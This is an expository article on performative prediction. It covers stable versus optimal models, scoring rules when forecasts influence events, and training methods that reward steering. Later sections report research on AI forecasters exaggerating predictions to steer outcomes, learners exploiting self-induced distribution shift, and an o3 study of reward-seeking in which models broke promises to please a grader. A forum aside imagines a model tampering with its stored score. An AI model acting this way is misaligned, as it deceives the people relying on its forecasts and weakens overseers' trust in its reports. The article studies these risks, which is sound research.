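The paper's theorem on self-reference concerns a series of sentences, one for each day. The nth sentence is true if and only if its own price on day n is below p, a fixed rational number between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to p as n grows. If p is 0.4, the sentences behave like the disaster in the warning example, and the price approaches 40 cents.

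This is because a trader could exploit any lasting gap. Suppose p is 0.5 and the price repeatedly falls below 49 cents. Each time, the sentence would be true, so a trader could buy a share for less than 49 cents and later collect a dollar. By waiting for each payment before buying again, the trader could make unlimited profits at limited risk.

After day n, anyone with enough computing power can work out what the price was that day. Once this has been deduced, the sentence's price moves from 50 cents toward $1 or zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the proportion of these sentences that are true returns arbitrarily close to p again and again, but they do not prove that it settles there.

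As in smooth calibration, the price can be almost right and still let anyone who reads it precisely enough work out the answer. The excluded trader would gain about 50 cents every day, even after the price has converged.

The same difficulty limits how far a logical inductor can rely on its own later prices. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own future price is below 0.5. If that price turns out to be 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so its probability given such a price should be close to zero, not 0.5 or higher. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore state their self-trust theorem with a blurred threshold, which gives prices just above and just below the cutoff almost the same weight.

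They call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. They leave its running time open and prove that no computable formula can give the time a provable sentence's price will take to get close to $1, because such a formula would make it possible to decide which sentences are provable. The algorithm also makes no decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of choice for agents with similar limits, including agents that face other players who predict them.

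### What a designer can impose

In both constructions, the designer decides how the other parties can react. Machines that consult a reflective oracle receive only a yes or a no and cannot compute the odds behind it, but officials who read a published forecast of 40% can base an abrupt rule on that number. The forecaster could instead announce only "above 0.4" or "not above 0.4", choosing between them at random with the oracle's odds. Officials who knew the method could then ignore the announcement and act on the overall risk, which would defeat the randomization, just as reacting to a mixture's average forecast does.

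Logical induction's guarantees don't cover traders with abrupt strategies, but a real exchange has to deal with them. One example is a trader who places a limit order to buy at 50 cents or less. Suppose an exchange offered a contract that paid $1 if its own price at noon was below 50 cents. Enough limit orders at 50 cents would bring back the jump that the theorem excludes. A forecaster can't make its readers respond smoothly, although it can randomize or blur what it publishes.

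Reflective oracles also assume that every party consults the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate players, though reasonable for an agent that predicts its own behavior. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture. The assumption matters most when there are several equilibria. If bank depositors do whatever they expect the others to do, a shared oracle can lead them all to keep their money in the bank or all to withdraw it. With different oracles, some might expect a run and others not, and at least one group would be wrong.

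## How far stable predictions can be from optimal ones

Retraining, calibration methods and stable mixtures all lead to predictions that suit the data they produce. Operators usually want the lowest performative risk, which is a different goal. For the biased coin, the stable forecast's squared error was only 0.01 above the minimum, but in other cases the stable model is the worst one available.

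### When stable and optimal models must be close

Suppose the loss is γ-strongly convex and the distribution map is ε-sensitive. Perdomo and colleagues proved in their Theorem 4.3 that every stable model θ_PS and every optimal model θ_PO then satisfy

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

Here L is the loss's Lipschitz constant in the data, the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The theorem holds even if the influence ratio ρ is above 1 or there are several stable models.

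The proof compares the two models on the stable model's data. Let d be the distance between them. The stable model is the best one for those data, so by strong convexity the optimal model's loss on them is higher by at least (γ/2)d². Deploying the optimal model then moves the data by at most εd, which lowers its loss by at most Lεd. Together these give

PR(θ_PS) − PR(θ_PO) ≤ Lεd − (γ/2)d².

The left-hand side cannot be negative, because no model has a lower performative risk than the optimal one. The right-hand side therefore cannot be negative either, so d is at most 2Lε/γ.

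The same inequality limits the difference in loss. Its right-hand side is largest when d = Lε/γ, so a stable model's performative risk exceeds the minimum by at most L²ε²/(2γ). For the coin, L is 1 because the squared errors after heads and after tails never differ by more than 1. With ε = 0.3 and γ = 2, the two forecasts can differ by at most 0.3 and their losses by at most 0.0225. The actual differences are 0.16 and 0.010. Perdomo and colleagues give a looser bound on the difference in loss, which also depends on how steeply the loss changes with the parameters. For the coin, that bound is 0.69.

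*Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (Zhao, 2022) gives a cruder bound that requires neither strong convexity nor a smooth response. If changing the model moves the data distribution by at most B in earth mover's distance, a stable model's performative risk is at most LB above the minimum, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the data. For example, if a lender's choice of model changes whether a borrower defaults in at most 1% of cases, a stable model's expected squared error is at most 0.01 above the minimum.

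Zhao also points out that a stable model is optimal if the lowest achievable loss is the same on every distribution a deployment can produce.

### Stable predictions with the worst possible loss

Perdomo gives an example in which a forecaster is nearly perfectly calibrated but scores very poorly. An event has probability p + 0.01 after any forecast p up to 0.5, and p − 0.01 after any higher forecast, so no single forecast equals the probability it produces. But if the forecaster publishes 0.5 half of the time and a very slightly higher number the rest of the time, the forecasts are correct on average. Each one is also within about 0.01 of the true probability, so even an abrupt calibration test finds only a small error.

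But the event happens half the time, and the squared error is about 0.25. Always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, has a squared error of only 0.01. The worst single forecasts, 0.49 and 0.51, score 0.0001 worse than the calibrated mixture. Perdomo concludes that online calibration methods naturally lead to stability rather than optimality.

The jump in this response is not to blame. A continuous version, f(p) = 0.01 + 0.98p, has one stable forecast, 0.5, and its performative risk is

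0.01 + 0.96p − 0.96p².

The expected squared error is highest at a forecast of 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and lowest at 0 and 1, where it equals 0.01. Since ρ is 0.98, which is below 1, retraining is certain to converge to the stable forecast of 0.5, which is the worst one. A forecaster who starts at 0 and retrains 100 times ends up at about 0.43, and the expected squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.246. The distance theorem still holds, but its bound of 0.98 on the distance between the stable and optimal forecasts rules nothing out, because every forecast is within 0.5 of the stable one.

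Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that the excess loss of a stable model can be arbitrarily large. In their example the outcome z equals εθ and the loss is

−βθz + (γ/2)θ².

For example, suppose a shop gives a product shelf space θ, and customers' interest in the product is z = εθ. The shop earns βθz and pays (γ/2)θ² for the space. If β and γ are 1 and ε is 0.75, its profit is 0.25θ², so more space is always better. But when the shop retrains, it treats z as fixed, and the most profitable amount of space is then z. The shop therefore cuts the space by a quarter in every round until almost nothing is left. Zero is the only stable choice and also the least profitable one. If the shop has room for 10 units, it gives up a profit of 25, and if it has room for 100, it gives up 2,500.

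The constant L in this example grows with the largest permitted θ, so the bound on the distance also grows and never rules anything out. In both examples, the stable point is the worst point when ρ exceeds one half. Retraining always converges when ρ is below 1, so when ρ is between one half and 1, retraining can reliably lead to the worst model.

Stability can also be no help in distinguishing between models. In another example by Miller and colleagues, the average outcome always equals the forecast, and the spread of outcomes is proportional to the forecast. Every forecast is then stable, but only a forecast of zero has no error.

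### When no forecast is optimal

In the warning example, a forecast of 0.4 or less lets the disaster happen and has a squared error of at least 0.36. A higher forecast p has an error of p², which approaches 0.16 as p falls toward 0.4 but never reaches it, so no forecast is optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues wrote in 2020 that performative optima "are always guaranteed to exist", with a footnote saying that this allows infinite parameters. Allowing infinite values gives an optimum to the shop with unlimited room, for which more space is always better. It does not help in the warning example, where forecasts already lie in a closed and bounded range and the jump alone removes the minimum. The threshold example in the same paper avoids this problem because the losses on both sides of its jump approach the same value. The warning example would have a minimum if the officials also acted at exactly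 0.4.

A smooth response rules out a missing optimum. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) shows that the performative risk changes at a limited rate if the distribution map is ε-sensitive and the loss changes at a limited rate in both the data and the parameters. The performative risk is then continuous, so it has a minimum on any closed and bounded set of models. In practice, a missing optimum is a minor problem. A forecaster who rounds to whole percentages can publish 0.41 and get a risk within 0.01 of the unattainable 0.16.

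### Why randomizing does not lower the minimum

Randomizing can create stability where no single forecast is stable, but it cannot reduce the lowest achievable performative risk. People respond to the forecast drawn, so a mixture's performative risk is the weighted average of its forecasts' risks and cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

| Policy in the warning example | Disasters | Squared error | Stability gap |
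|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.40 | All | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Always 0.41 | None | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| 0.40 with probability 0.4, otherwise 0.41 | 40% | 0.245 | 0.005 |

Near-stability therefore costs the forecaster about 0.08 in squared error here.

### Conditions that make the performative risk convex

Retraining ignores how a new model would change the data. To find an optimum, an operator has to account for that change for models that nobody has deployed yet. The loss may also have several low points. With the response 0.01 + 0.98p, a forecaster who starts at 0.4 and keeps moving in the direction that lowers the loss ends at 0, while one who starts at 0.6 ends at 1.

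Miller and colleagues found conditions under which the performative risk is convex, so that moving downhill leads to an optimum from any starting point. One condition is that ρ is at most one half. The other, which they call *mixture dominance*, concerns the data produced by the average of two models. On those data, no candidate may have a higher loss than on a pool of the two models' own data, mixed in the same proportions. A yes-or-no event whose probability changes linearly with the parameters meets this condition. The performative risk then has a curvature of at least

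γ − 2εβ.

For the biased coin, the second derivative of the expected loss is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, which matches the formula 0.5 − 0.7p + 0.4p². For the response 0.01 + 0.98p, the second derivative is negative, so the loss curve is concave instead of convex.

Strong influence is sometimes harmless, as in Miller and colleagues' example of election forecasts that shift the margin by an amount linear in θ and leave its random variation unchanged. The forecast error is then linear in θ, so the average squared error is convex however large the shift is. The coin example differs because the forecast also changes how random the outcome is.

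Once the performative risk is convex, an operator can deploy slightly altered models, compare their losses and move toward the better ones. With d parameters, getting within Δ of the minimum this way takes about d²/Δ² data points. Miller and colleagues propose a faster method in two stages for cases where the data have the form

z = z₀ + μθ,

with z₀ unaffected by the model. The operator first deploys randomly chosen models and estimates μ by regression. The operator then collects data under the model θ = 0 and uses the estimate of μ to calculate the best model without further deployments. This takes about d/Δ data points. With 10 parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is 1,000 instead of a million, ignoring constants.

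They tested both methods on the simulated loan applicants from the 2020 paper. The two-stage method needed a few thousand data points, while the slower method had not fully converged after a million. When applicants could easily game the predictions (ε = 100), only the two-stage method remained accurate. However, the test favored it because the simulated applicants respond in exactly the linear way the method assumes.

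Miller and colleagues also found that both methods were more accurate than retraining at ε = 0.0001. They took this as evidence that stable models do much worse than optimal ones even under weak influence, but the retraining methods had probably not converged. At this ε, applicants shift each feature by only a ten-thousandth of its weight in the model, so unless the weights are huge, the stable and optimal models must have almost the same loss.

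Zhao relaxed the convexity condition so that the loss needs suitable curvature only toward the optimal model, and only on the data that model produces. But Zhao's theorems assume that the optimal model is also stable, which excludes the cases where the distinction between stable and optimal models matters.

### Searching by trial deployments

Jagadeesan and colleagues do without convexity. They treat the search as a bandit problem, in which one learns how good an option is by trying it. In an ordinary bandit problem, each trial reveals only the payoff of the option tried. Here, a deployment also produces data, on which the operator can calculate the loss of every other model. If the operator deploys θ, the performative risk of another model θ′ differs from its loss on D(θ) by at most

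Lε‖θ − θ′‖.

The operator can therefore discard any model whose risk would be too high even in the best case.

With the biased coin, the forecaster can rule out half of the candidates after a single deployment, without trying them. Suppose the forecaster publishes 0.5, observes heads 65% of the time and has a squared error of 0.25. On those data, a forecast of 0.5 − u would have had an error of 0.25 + 0.3u + u². Deploying that forecast could lower its error by at most 0.3u, to 0.25 + u². Every forecast below 0.5 is therefore worse than 0.5.

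The method assumes that the operator knows limits on the sensitivity ε and on L. The loss can depend on the parameters in any way. The method's main drawback is the number of deployments it needs. After T deployments, the bound on the final model's excess risk is proportional to T to the power −1/(k + 2), where k reflects how many nearly optimal models there are and can be as large as the number of parameters. If k is 10, halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many deployments. Zhao objects that exploring the whole space of models is often infeasible, and people have to live with the bad models that an operator tries along the way.

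### Modeling how each person responds

Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, learn a model of how outcomes respond to predictions or decisions. They assume that a prediction or decision can change a person's outcome but not the person's features. This assumption fits a school's early warning system, since a risk score may affect whether a student graduates but not the student's past test results. It fails for loan applicants who change their features to get a better score.

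Outcomes must be yes or no, and the list of possible decisions must be finite. The probability of the outcome can then depend in any way on the person's features and the decision. An operator who knew these probabilities could easily find the optimum by picking the decision with the lowest expected loss for each person separately.

Because the true probabilities may be too complicated to learn, Kim and Perdomo learn a simpler model, called a *performative omnipredictor*, that is good enough for choosing decisions. For every loss function in a chosen collection, acting on this model is nearly as good as using the best rule from a chosen set. A school could use it to minimize forecasting error or to maximize graduations, without retraining.

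The algorithm needs a standard supervised learning method and data in which each person's decision was assigned at random, as in a randomized trial. Collecting such data can cause harm. In the warning example, a trial that published random whole-percentage forecasts would publish 40% or less about two-fifths of the time, and a disaster would follow each of those forecasts. But the trial would reveal the threshold without assuming smoothness. Because the list of forecasts is finite, one of them must also be best. For squared error, the best forecast is 41%.

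An operator who already knows how people respond can avoid a trial deployment. For responses that shift outcomes linearly, *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) derives an adjusted average of the original data that gives an unbiased estimate of any model's performative risk before anything is deployed.

Forecasts can also be conditional on what people do. In the warning example, the forecaster could announce that the disaster is certain without action and impossible with it, which stays true whatever the officials decide. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives conditions under which one round of retraining on such forecasts produces a model that is both stable and optimal. The conditions are that every action has some chance of occurring in every kind of case, and that the forecast affects the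 outcome only through the action. Optimal here means only that the stated probabilities are as close as possible to the true ones. A forecaster judged this way gains nothing from making outcomes less random, which removes the usual source of the gap between stable and optimal predictions.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between learning and steering as ways to lower the performative risk. Learning means fitting the patterns in the existing data more closely. Steering means moving people toward outcomes that the model predicts well. When an operator replaces a model θ with another model φ, the change in performative risk is the sum of two differences:

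- learning: the loss of φ on D(θ) minus the loss of θ on D(θ)
- steering: the loss of φ on D(φ) minus the loss of φ on D(θ)

If θ is stable, no other model has a lower loss on D(θ), so the learning part cannot be negative and any improvement on θ must come from steering. For example, when the response is 0.01 + 0.98p, the stable forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25. A forecast of 0 would have a squared error of 0.5 on the same data, so it is much worse judged by learning alone. But if the forecaster publishes 0, the event almost never happens, and the error falls to 0.01.

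Steering can lower the loss by at most L times the distance that the data move. A small lender moves the data very little, so it has to improve mainly by learning. A dominant platform may find steering easier. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect this to competition policy using performative power, which measures how much a platform can steer people through its predictions.

A lower loss does not show that steering has helped anyone. If a bank fails 1% of the time after a forecast of 0 and 99% of the time after a forecast of 1, both forecasts have an expected squared error of 0.01, so an AI forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank. In the warning example, by contrast, the forecasts with the smallest errors also prevent every disaster.

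Kim and Perdomo let decision-makers state which outcome they want. For a school, the loss could be 1 for each student who does not graduate and 0 for each who does, regardless of how accurate the prediction was. If the forecaster in the warning example minimized only the number of disasters, it would be optimal to predict disaster with certainty every time, even though the prediction would always be false. Officials who noticed this might stop acting on the forecasts, which would then no longer prevent disasters.

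## Which predictions AI training rewards

Developers usually reward an AI forecaster for accuracy alone. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), for example, trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to read about an event and state the probability p that it would happen. The reward was −(p − y)², where y was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If forecasts influence events, the same reward can lead to a self-consistent forecast or to one that steers the outcome, depending on how the training algorithm uses the reward.

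### Why accuracy scores reward honesty

A scoring rule S(p, y) gives the forecaster's score for publishing p when the outcome is y. Let S(p, q) be the expected score when the event has true probability q. The rule is *proper* if no forecast has a higher expected score than q, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a lower one. The reward above is strictly proper, because its expected value is −(p − q)² − q(1 − q) and only the first term depends on p. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Language models learn to predict text by maximizing it.

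All proper rules share a simple structure, which Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery described in 2007. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is q, and let g be the slope of G. Then G is convex, and

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

The right-hand side is the tangent to G at p, evaluated at q. The forecaster chooses this tangent by publishing p. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so the best choice is the tangent that touches the curve at q, which means publishing p = q.

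Such rewards improve forecasts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes training copies of one language model with five different proper rules, using news questions whose answers were already known. Most of the trained copies forecast better than the original. The copies trained on squared error and on the logarithmic score each did best on the score they were trained on, and the logarithmic copy was also the best calibrated.

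### How influence changes the best forecast

The argument for honesty assumes that q stays the same whatever the forecaster publishes. If the forecast influences the event, q becomes f(p), and the expected score is G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p). Its slope in p is

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

The first term pulls the forecast toward the probability that it produces. The second is the gain from moving the event itself toward probabilities where scores are higher. At the best forecast, unless that is 0 or 1, the two terms cancel. For squared error, g(p) = 2p − 1 and g′(p) = 2, so

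p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½).

The left-hand side is the misreport, which grows with the forecast's influence and with the forecast's distance from one half. For the biased coin, the optimal forecast is 0.875 and the slope of the response is 0.3, so the formula gives 0.3 × 0.375 = 0.1125. This equals the gap between the forecast and the resulting 0.7625 probability of heads. The logarithmic score leads to a smaller exaggeration. Its optimal forecast is about 0.81, which results in a 0.743 probability of heads.

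When the response is self-defeating, the forecaster gains by understating the risk. For example, if warnings prompt precautions, a disaster might have probability 0.9 − 0.3p after a forecast p. The self-consistent forecast is 0.692, but a forecast of about 0.656 minimizes the expected squared error, and the disaster then happens 70.3% of the time. The lower forecast prompts fewer precautions, which makes the disaster slightly more likely and therefore easier to predict.

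A forecast's effect on the outcome can matter far more than its error. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Emery Cooper and Rubi Hudson give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent, meaning that publishing one makes a run exactly that likely. Under squared error, however, a forecast of 100% scores best, and publishing it leads to a run 94.6% of the time. That forecast is off by only about five percentage points, but publishing 10% would have been exactly right and would probably have saved the bank.

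A proper scoring rule can also include a term that depends only on the outcome. For example, squared error remains strictly proper if the forecaster gets a bonus of 1 whenever the coin lands heads, because the forecast doesn't affect the expected bonus when q is fixed. Once the forecast influences the coin, the bonus rewards the forecaster for producing heads, and the best forecast rises from 0.875 to 1. Two rules that give the same incentives to a forecaster with no influence on the outcome can therefore give different incentives to one that has influence.

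### The search for an honest scoring rule

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem entirely. If every forecast fulfills itself exactly, so that f(p) = p, then some other forecast scores higher than p*, for any such rule and any p* strictly between 0 and 1, because G is strictly convex. If the influence weakens very slightly, so that every outcome moves a little toward p*, then only p* is still self-consistent. But the scores barely change, so the other forecast still scores higher.

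Such cases are common. At a self-consistent forecast the first term of the slope is zero, so the forecast can be the best one only if the second term is zero too. For squared error, the second term is zero only if the forecast is exactly one half or the response is flat at that point. The researchers proved that for a randomly drawn smooth response, under mild conditions, the best forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it lies on the boundary of the possible forecasts.

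They also proved limits on the error. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, if the response has a slope of at most L, the best forecast misses the true probability by at most L/2. If L is below 1, its distance from the unique self-consistent forecast is at most

L/(1 − L) × |p − ½|.

For the coin this comes to 0.161, which is the actual distance between 0.875 and 0.714.

With only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the misreport as small as desired. The misreport is f′(p)g(p)/g′(p), so it is small when the rule's slope g is small compared with the slope's rate of change g′. If g(p) = exp(Kp), the ratio g/g′ is 1/K everywhere, so raising K shrinks the misreport. With K = 30, the best-scoring forecast for the biased coin is 0.729, and the coin then lands heads 71.9% of the time.

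But this rule barely penalizes some errors. The penalty for a small misstatement is proportional to g′, so with K = 30 it is about 150 times as large near 67% as near 50%, and about 26 billion times as large near 90% as near 10%. A model trained this way might learn very little about low-probability events. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues compare the imbalance to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one half. They proved that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

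The exponential rule still rewards some self-consistent forecasts more than others. Its G rises with p, so the highest one gets the best score. For the bank with self-consistent forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1, the highest is 1, which means certain failure. A mirror-image rule would reward a forecast of certain survival most, but the designer would have to know in advance which outcome to favor.

This remedy fails with three or more outcomes. If we know only that the response's strength is at most L, then for every proper rule and small L, some responses make the best forecast wrong by at least an amount proportional to L. Influence can now push the outcome along a contour line of G, as well as up or down its slope. To keep the misreport below ε in every direction, a smooth rule would need contour lines that bend at least as sharply as a circle of radius ε/L. Contours that tight can enclose only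 a tiny region, so they cannot fill the triangle of possible forecasts.

The researchers simulated forecasters who maximize a squared-error score to see how large the errors might be. With two outcomes, the largest misreport matched the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. At a slope of 0.5, a forecast can be off by as much as 25 percentage points. The largest misreport fell at steeper slopes because the response came closer to fulfilling every forecast exactly.

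For five outcomes they generated 1,000 random linear responses, and 948 of the calculations finished in time.

| Five-outcome simulation | Average | Middle half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the best forecast to the true probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 to 0.138 |
| Distance from the best forecast to the self-consistent one | 0.152 | 0.044 to 0.210 |

These are straight-line distances between lists of probabilities. Moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of about 0.1. The general limit was much too pessimistic here, exceeding the actual misreport by 0.4 on average. The responses were randomly generated, not collected from a real audience, so the averages show that large errors are easy to produce but don't show that they are typical.

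### Stopping the gradient

Another remedy keeps the scoring rule and changes how the forecaster improves its score. The slope of the expected score had two terms, and only the second, g(p)f′(p), rewards steering. A *stop-gradient* is an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating a slope. Applied to the outcome, it removes the second term and leaves

g′(p)(f(p) − p),

which, for a strictly positive g′, is zero only where f(p) = p. For the coin at a forecast of 0.875, the first term is −0.225 and the second is +0.225. Without the second term the forecast falls until it reaches 0.714.

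In a forum post that became an appendix to the paper, Treutlein and Hudson describe this as a game between two parts of a predictor. One part chooses the forecast that scores best given a belief q about the event, and the other sets q to f(p). The Nash equilibria of this game are exactly the self-consistent forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson also proved that small steps from any nearby starting point lead to a self-consistent forecast if the response has a slope below 1 at that forecast.

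The forecast the process ends on depends on its starting point, not on which self-consistent forecast would score best. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than maximizing the score directly, because the forecasts are honest and the predictor does not choose among futures. They do not consider it safe in general, since a self-consistent forecast may describe a terrible outcome and a predictor may still have to shape events to find one. They would prefer an AI that predicts only things it cannot influence.

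### Training methods that reward steering

Few developers add a stop-gradient for this purpose, but common training methods often have the same effect. A model trained on past records cannot change them, so training does not reward it for steering outcomes. The same holds when a model makes live forecasts and is then adjusted to move each forecast toward the outcome. For squared error, this adjustment is proportional to y − p, where p is the forecast and y is the outcome, and y is treated as a constant even if the forecast helped cause it.

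Reinforcement learning uses the same score differently. In a policy-gradient method, the model tries various forecasts, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely, without calculating what another forecast would have scored for the same outcome. With the biased coin, a forecast of 0.875 scores about 0.01 higher on average than the self-consistent one, so the algorithm moves toward that exaggerated forecast. Treutlein and Hudson point out that Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each possible forecast and picks the highest, would do the same. A search over training settings that keeps the one with the lowest total loss would too.

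The incentive to steer can be hard to detect in noisy data. A single coin toss changes the score by far more than 0.01, so seeing the difference clearly would take roughly 5,000 tosses at each of the two forecasts. A forecaster with little influence over each event may therefore learn to steer very slowly, if at all.

Steering is sometimes better for the people affected. In the warning example, moving the forecast slightly toward each outcome keeps it near the officials' threshold, and the disaster happens in about 40% of rounds, as it does with retraining on all past data. Reinforcement learning would tend to settle just above the threshold, where forecasts score best and the officials prevent every disaster.

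For reinforcement learning to reward steering, the model must also make its forecast before the event. Much current training instead uses questions that have already resolved. *AlphaBet* (2026), for example, describes forecasting agents that earn a squared-error reward on several dates for each archived question. With live questions, the same sum of rewards would favor an early forecast that made the event easier to predict later. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a system called FutureWorld lets a model research questions that are still open and rewards it once they resolve. If people acted on those forecasts in the meantime, a higher reward could come from either a better forecast or a more predictable event.

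### The Predict-O-Matic

In 2019 the researcher Abram Demski published a story about the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine that answers any question about the future and learns by reducing its prediction errors. Its makers worry that it will discover self-fulfilling prophecies. Shortly before, Demski had argued in the forum post *Partial Agency* that ordinary supervised learning gives such a machine little reason to manipulate its data.

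Suppose that a slightly worse answer to today's question would make tomorrow's question much easier. Training on today's question weakens whatever part of the network produced the worse answer. Training on tomorrow's question strengthens the parts that exploit the easy case, but these need not be the parts that made it easy. Demski compares the exploiting parts to parasites that benefit from the manipulation without bearing its losses. Training penalizes the manipulative part every day and gives it only a share of the gain, so less manipulative parts can displace it. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, is designed to credit earlier behavior with later rewards.

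This argument is informal, and Demski notes an exception. If training produces a single internal process that plans ahead, that process both causes the manipulation and benefits from it, so the gain no longer goes to other parts. A commenter added that such a process might manipulate today's score directly, for instance by tampering with the computer that stores it. Another replied that training was unlikely to produce a goal as complicated as the contents of a memory location, but neither had experimental evidence.

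A machine can also arrive at self-fulfilling prophecies without being rewarded for steering. If a person tends to do whatever the machine predicts, the machine learns the person's habits, its predictions reinforce them, and the person becomes steadily more regular. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, another forum post, describes operators who keep asking the same question. Each answer becomes part of the evidence for the next until the answers stop changing, as in repeated retraining.

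The same post describes a subtler route in which the machine believes that some other forecaster is always right, and revises its picture of the future until everything in it is consistent. In that picture, the other forecaster's prediction has to come true even after people have reacted to it. The machine therefore searches for a self-consistent forecast as part of ordinary reasoning, and removing its knowledge of itself would not prevent this.

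### Hidden incentives to shift the data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when learning algorithms start to exploit their influence. They call an incentive hidden if some behavior would improve performance but the algorithm would not learn it, even with unlimited training. They were concerned that a developer could accidentally reveal such an incentive by changing the algorithm without changing the reward.

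In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no random variation in the next round. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now to get a smaller one later. With ordinary gradient training, the learner almost never did this, so it passed the test.

The researchers then added population-based training, a common way to tune a learning algorithm. It trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that happened to make its own future easier looked like a better predictor, so it was copied more often. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, and more frequent replacement also led to more failures.

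The second test was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more immediately, while cooperating earns a full point more in the next round. The researchers set the agent to maximize only its immediate reward, so it passes the test if it defects. Population-based training again led to failures, and so did plain Q-learning, which cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Q-learning does not look ahead in this setting, but an agent that cooperates now has usually also cooperated just before, so it learns to associate cooperation with the higher rewards that the earlier move produced. An algorithm set to maximize only immediate reward can therefore still learn to act in ways that increase its future reward.

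A simulated news service gave similar results. The researchers programmed its readers to become more interested in the topics of articles they were shown and to drift away if they disliked the selection. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership and its interests faster. It caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy, but only above 60% accuracy. Because the readers' reactions were programmed, the results are limited evidence about real readers.

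They also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's manipulation benefited another learner. This largely removed the problem in the two simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) trained small networks to predict the results of eight possible actions while a simulated decision-maker chose among them. Hudson deliberately let the gradient run through the decision. The networks became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then dropped sharply. They were influencing the choice toward predictable actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Afterwards, cutting the gradient through the decision reduced the manipulation.

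### Whether trained models pursue their score

Hudson also lists ways steering could arise when nobody trains through the outcome. A model might search over possible forecasts internally and pick the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on past records might behave differently once it can affect what it predicts. Competition might also favor systems that steer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that picking the top-ranked forecaster rewards overconfident bets, so choosing winners can distort forecasts even when the forecasts have no influence.

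This last possibility depends on what the model has learned to aim for. One model may have learned to report what it believes, and another to report whatever will score best. Their answers differ only when forecasts have influence, so they give the same answers to past questions, and no amount of training on those questions can distinguish between them.

Recent experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can produce the second kind of model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and a second copy on invented documents with the two preferences reversed. Both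 copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, models also became more likely to follow the grader's preferences about programming style as training went on. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please a known authority, such as users or the company's leadership, and they used the method to correctly identify that authority on short programming tasks. They caution that an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents could still have affected the results.

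These experiments concern coding and honesty. A model that follows a grader's preferences in those settings won't necessarily manipulate events to improve a forecasting score. To do that, it would also have to recognize its influence, estimate how people will respond, and expect someone to score the forecast. Still, the results weaken the assumption that a forecaster trained on past questions will keep reporting its beliefs.

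Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no direct test of whether language-model forecasters steer outcomes that respond to their forecasts. A simulation of the biased coin would be enough for a first test. The model's prediction should settle near 0.71 if it treats the outcome as given, and near 0.88 if it steers the outcome to improve its squared-error score.

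## Which self-influencing predictions can be safe

A self-consistent prediction may do more harm than an inaccurate one. In the warning example, 40% of the disasters happen under the nearly stable mixture. Always publishing 0.41 prevents them all, although each forecast is then wrong by 41 percentage points.

The forecast of 0.41 also has a lower squared error than the mixture, but only because of where the threshold lies. If the officials acted only on forecasts above 0.6, the forecast with the smallest error would be exactly 0.6. The officials would then do nothing, and the disaster would happen every time.

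### Several forecasts that would each come true

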